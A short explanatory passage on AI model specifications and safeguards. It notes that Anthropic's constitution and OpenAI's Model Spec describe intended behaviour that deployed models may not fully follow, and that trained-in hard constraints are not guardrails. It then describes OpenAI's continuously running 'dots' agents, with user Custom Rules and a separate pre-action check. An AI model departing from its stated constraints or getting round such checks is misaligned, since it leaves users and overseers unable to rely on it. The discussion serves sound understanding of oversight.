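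Both documents also describe intended behaviour, which a model may not follow. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A hard constraint in such a document is worded firmly, but the model learns it through training like everything else, so it is not a guardrail.

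OpenAI combines the model's judgement with other safeguards for agents that act on people's accounts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as agents that run continuously, each on its own computer, and work across the apps a user connects. The user can set Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. A user who hasn't thought to write a rule about medical appointments depends on the dot's judgement and that check.
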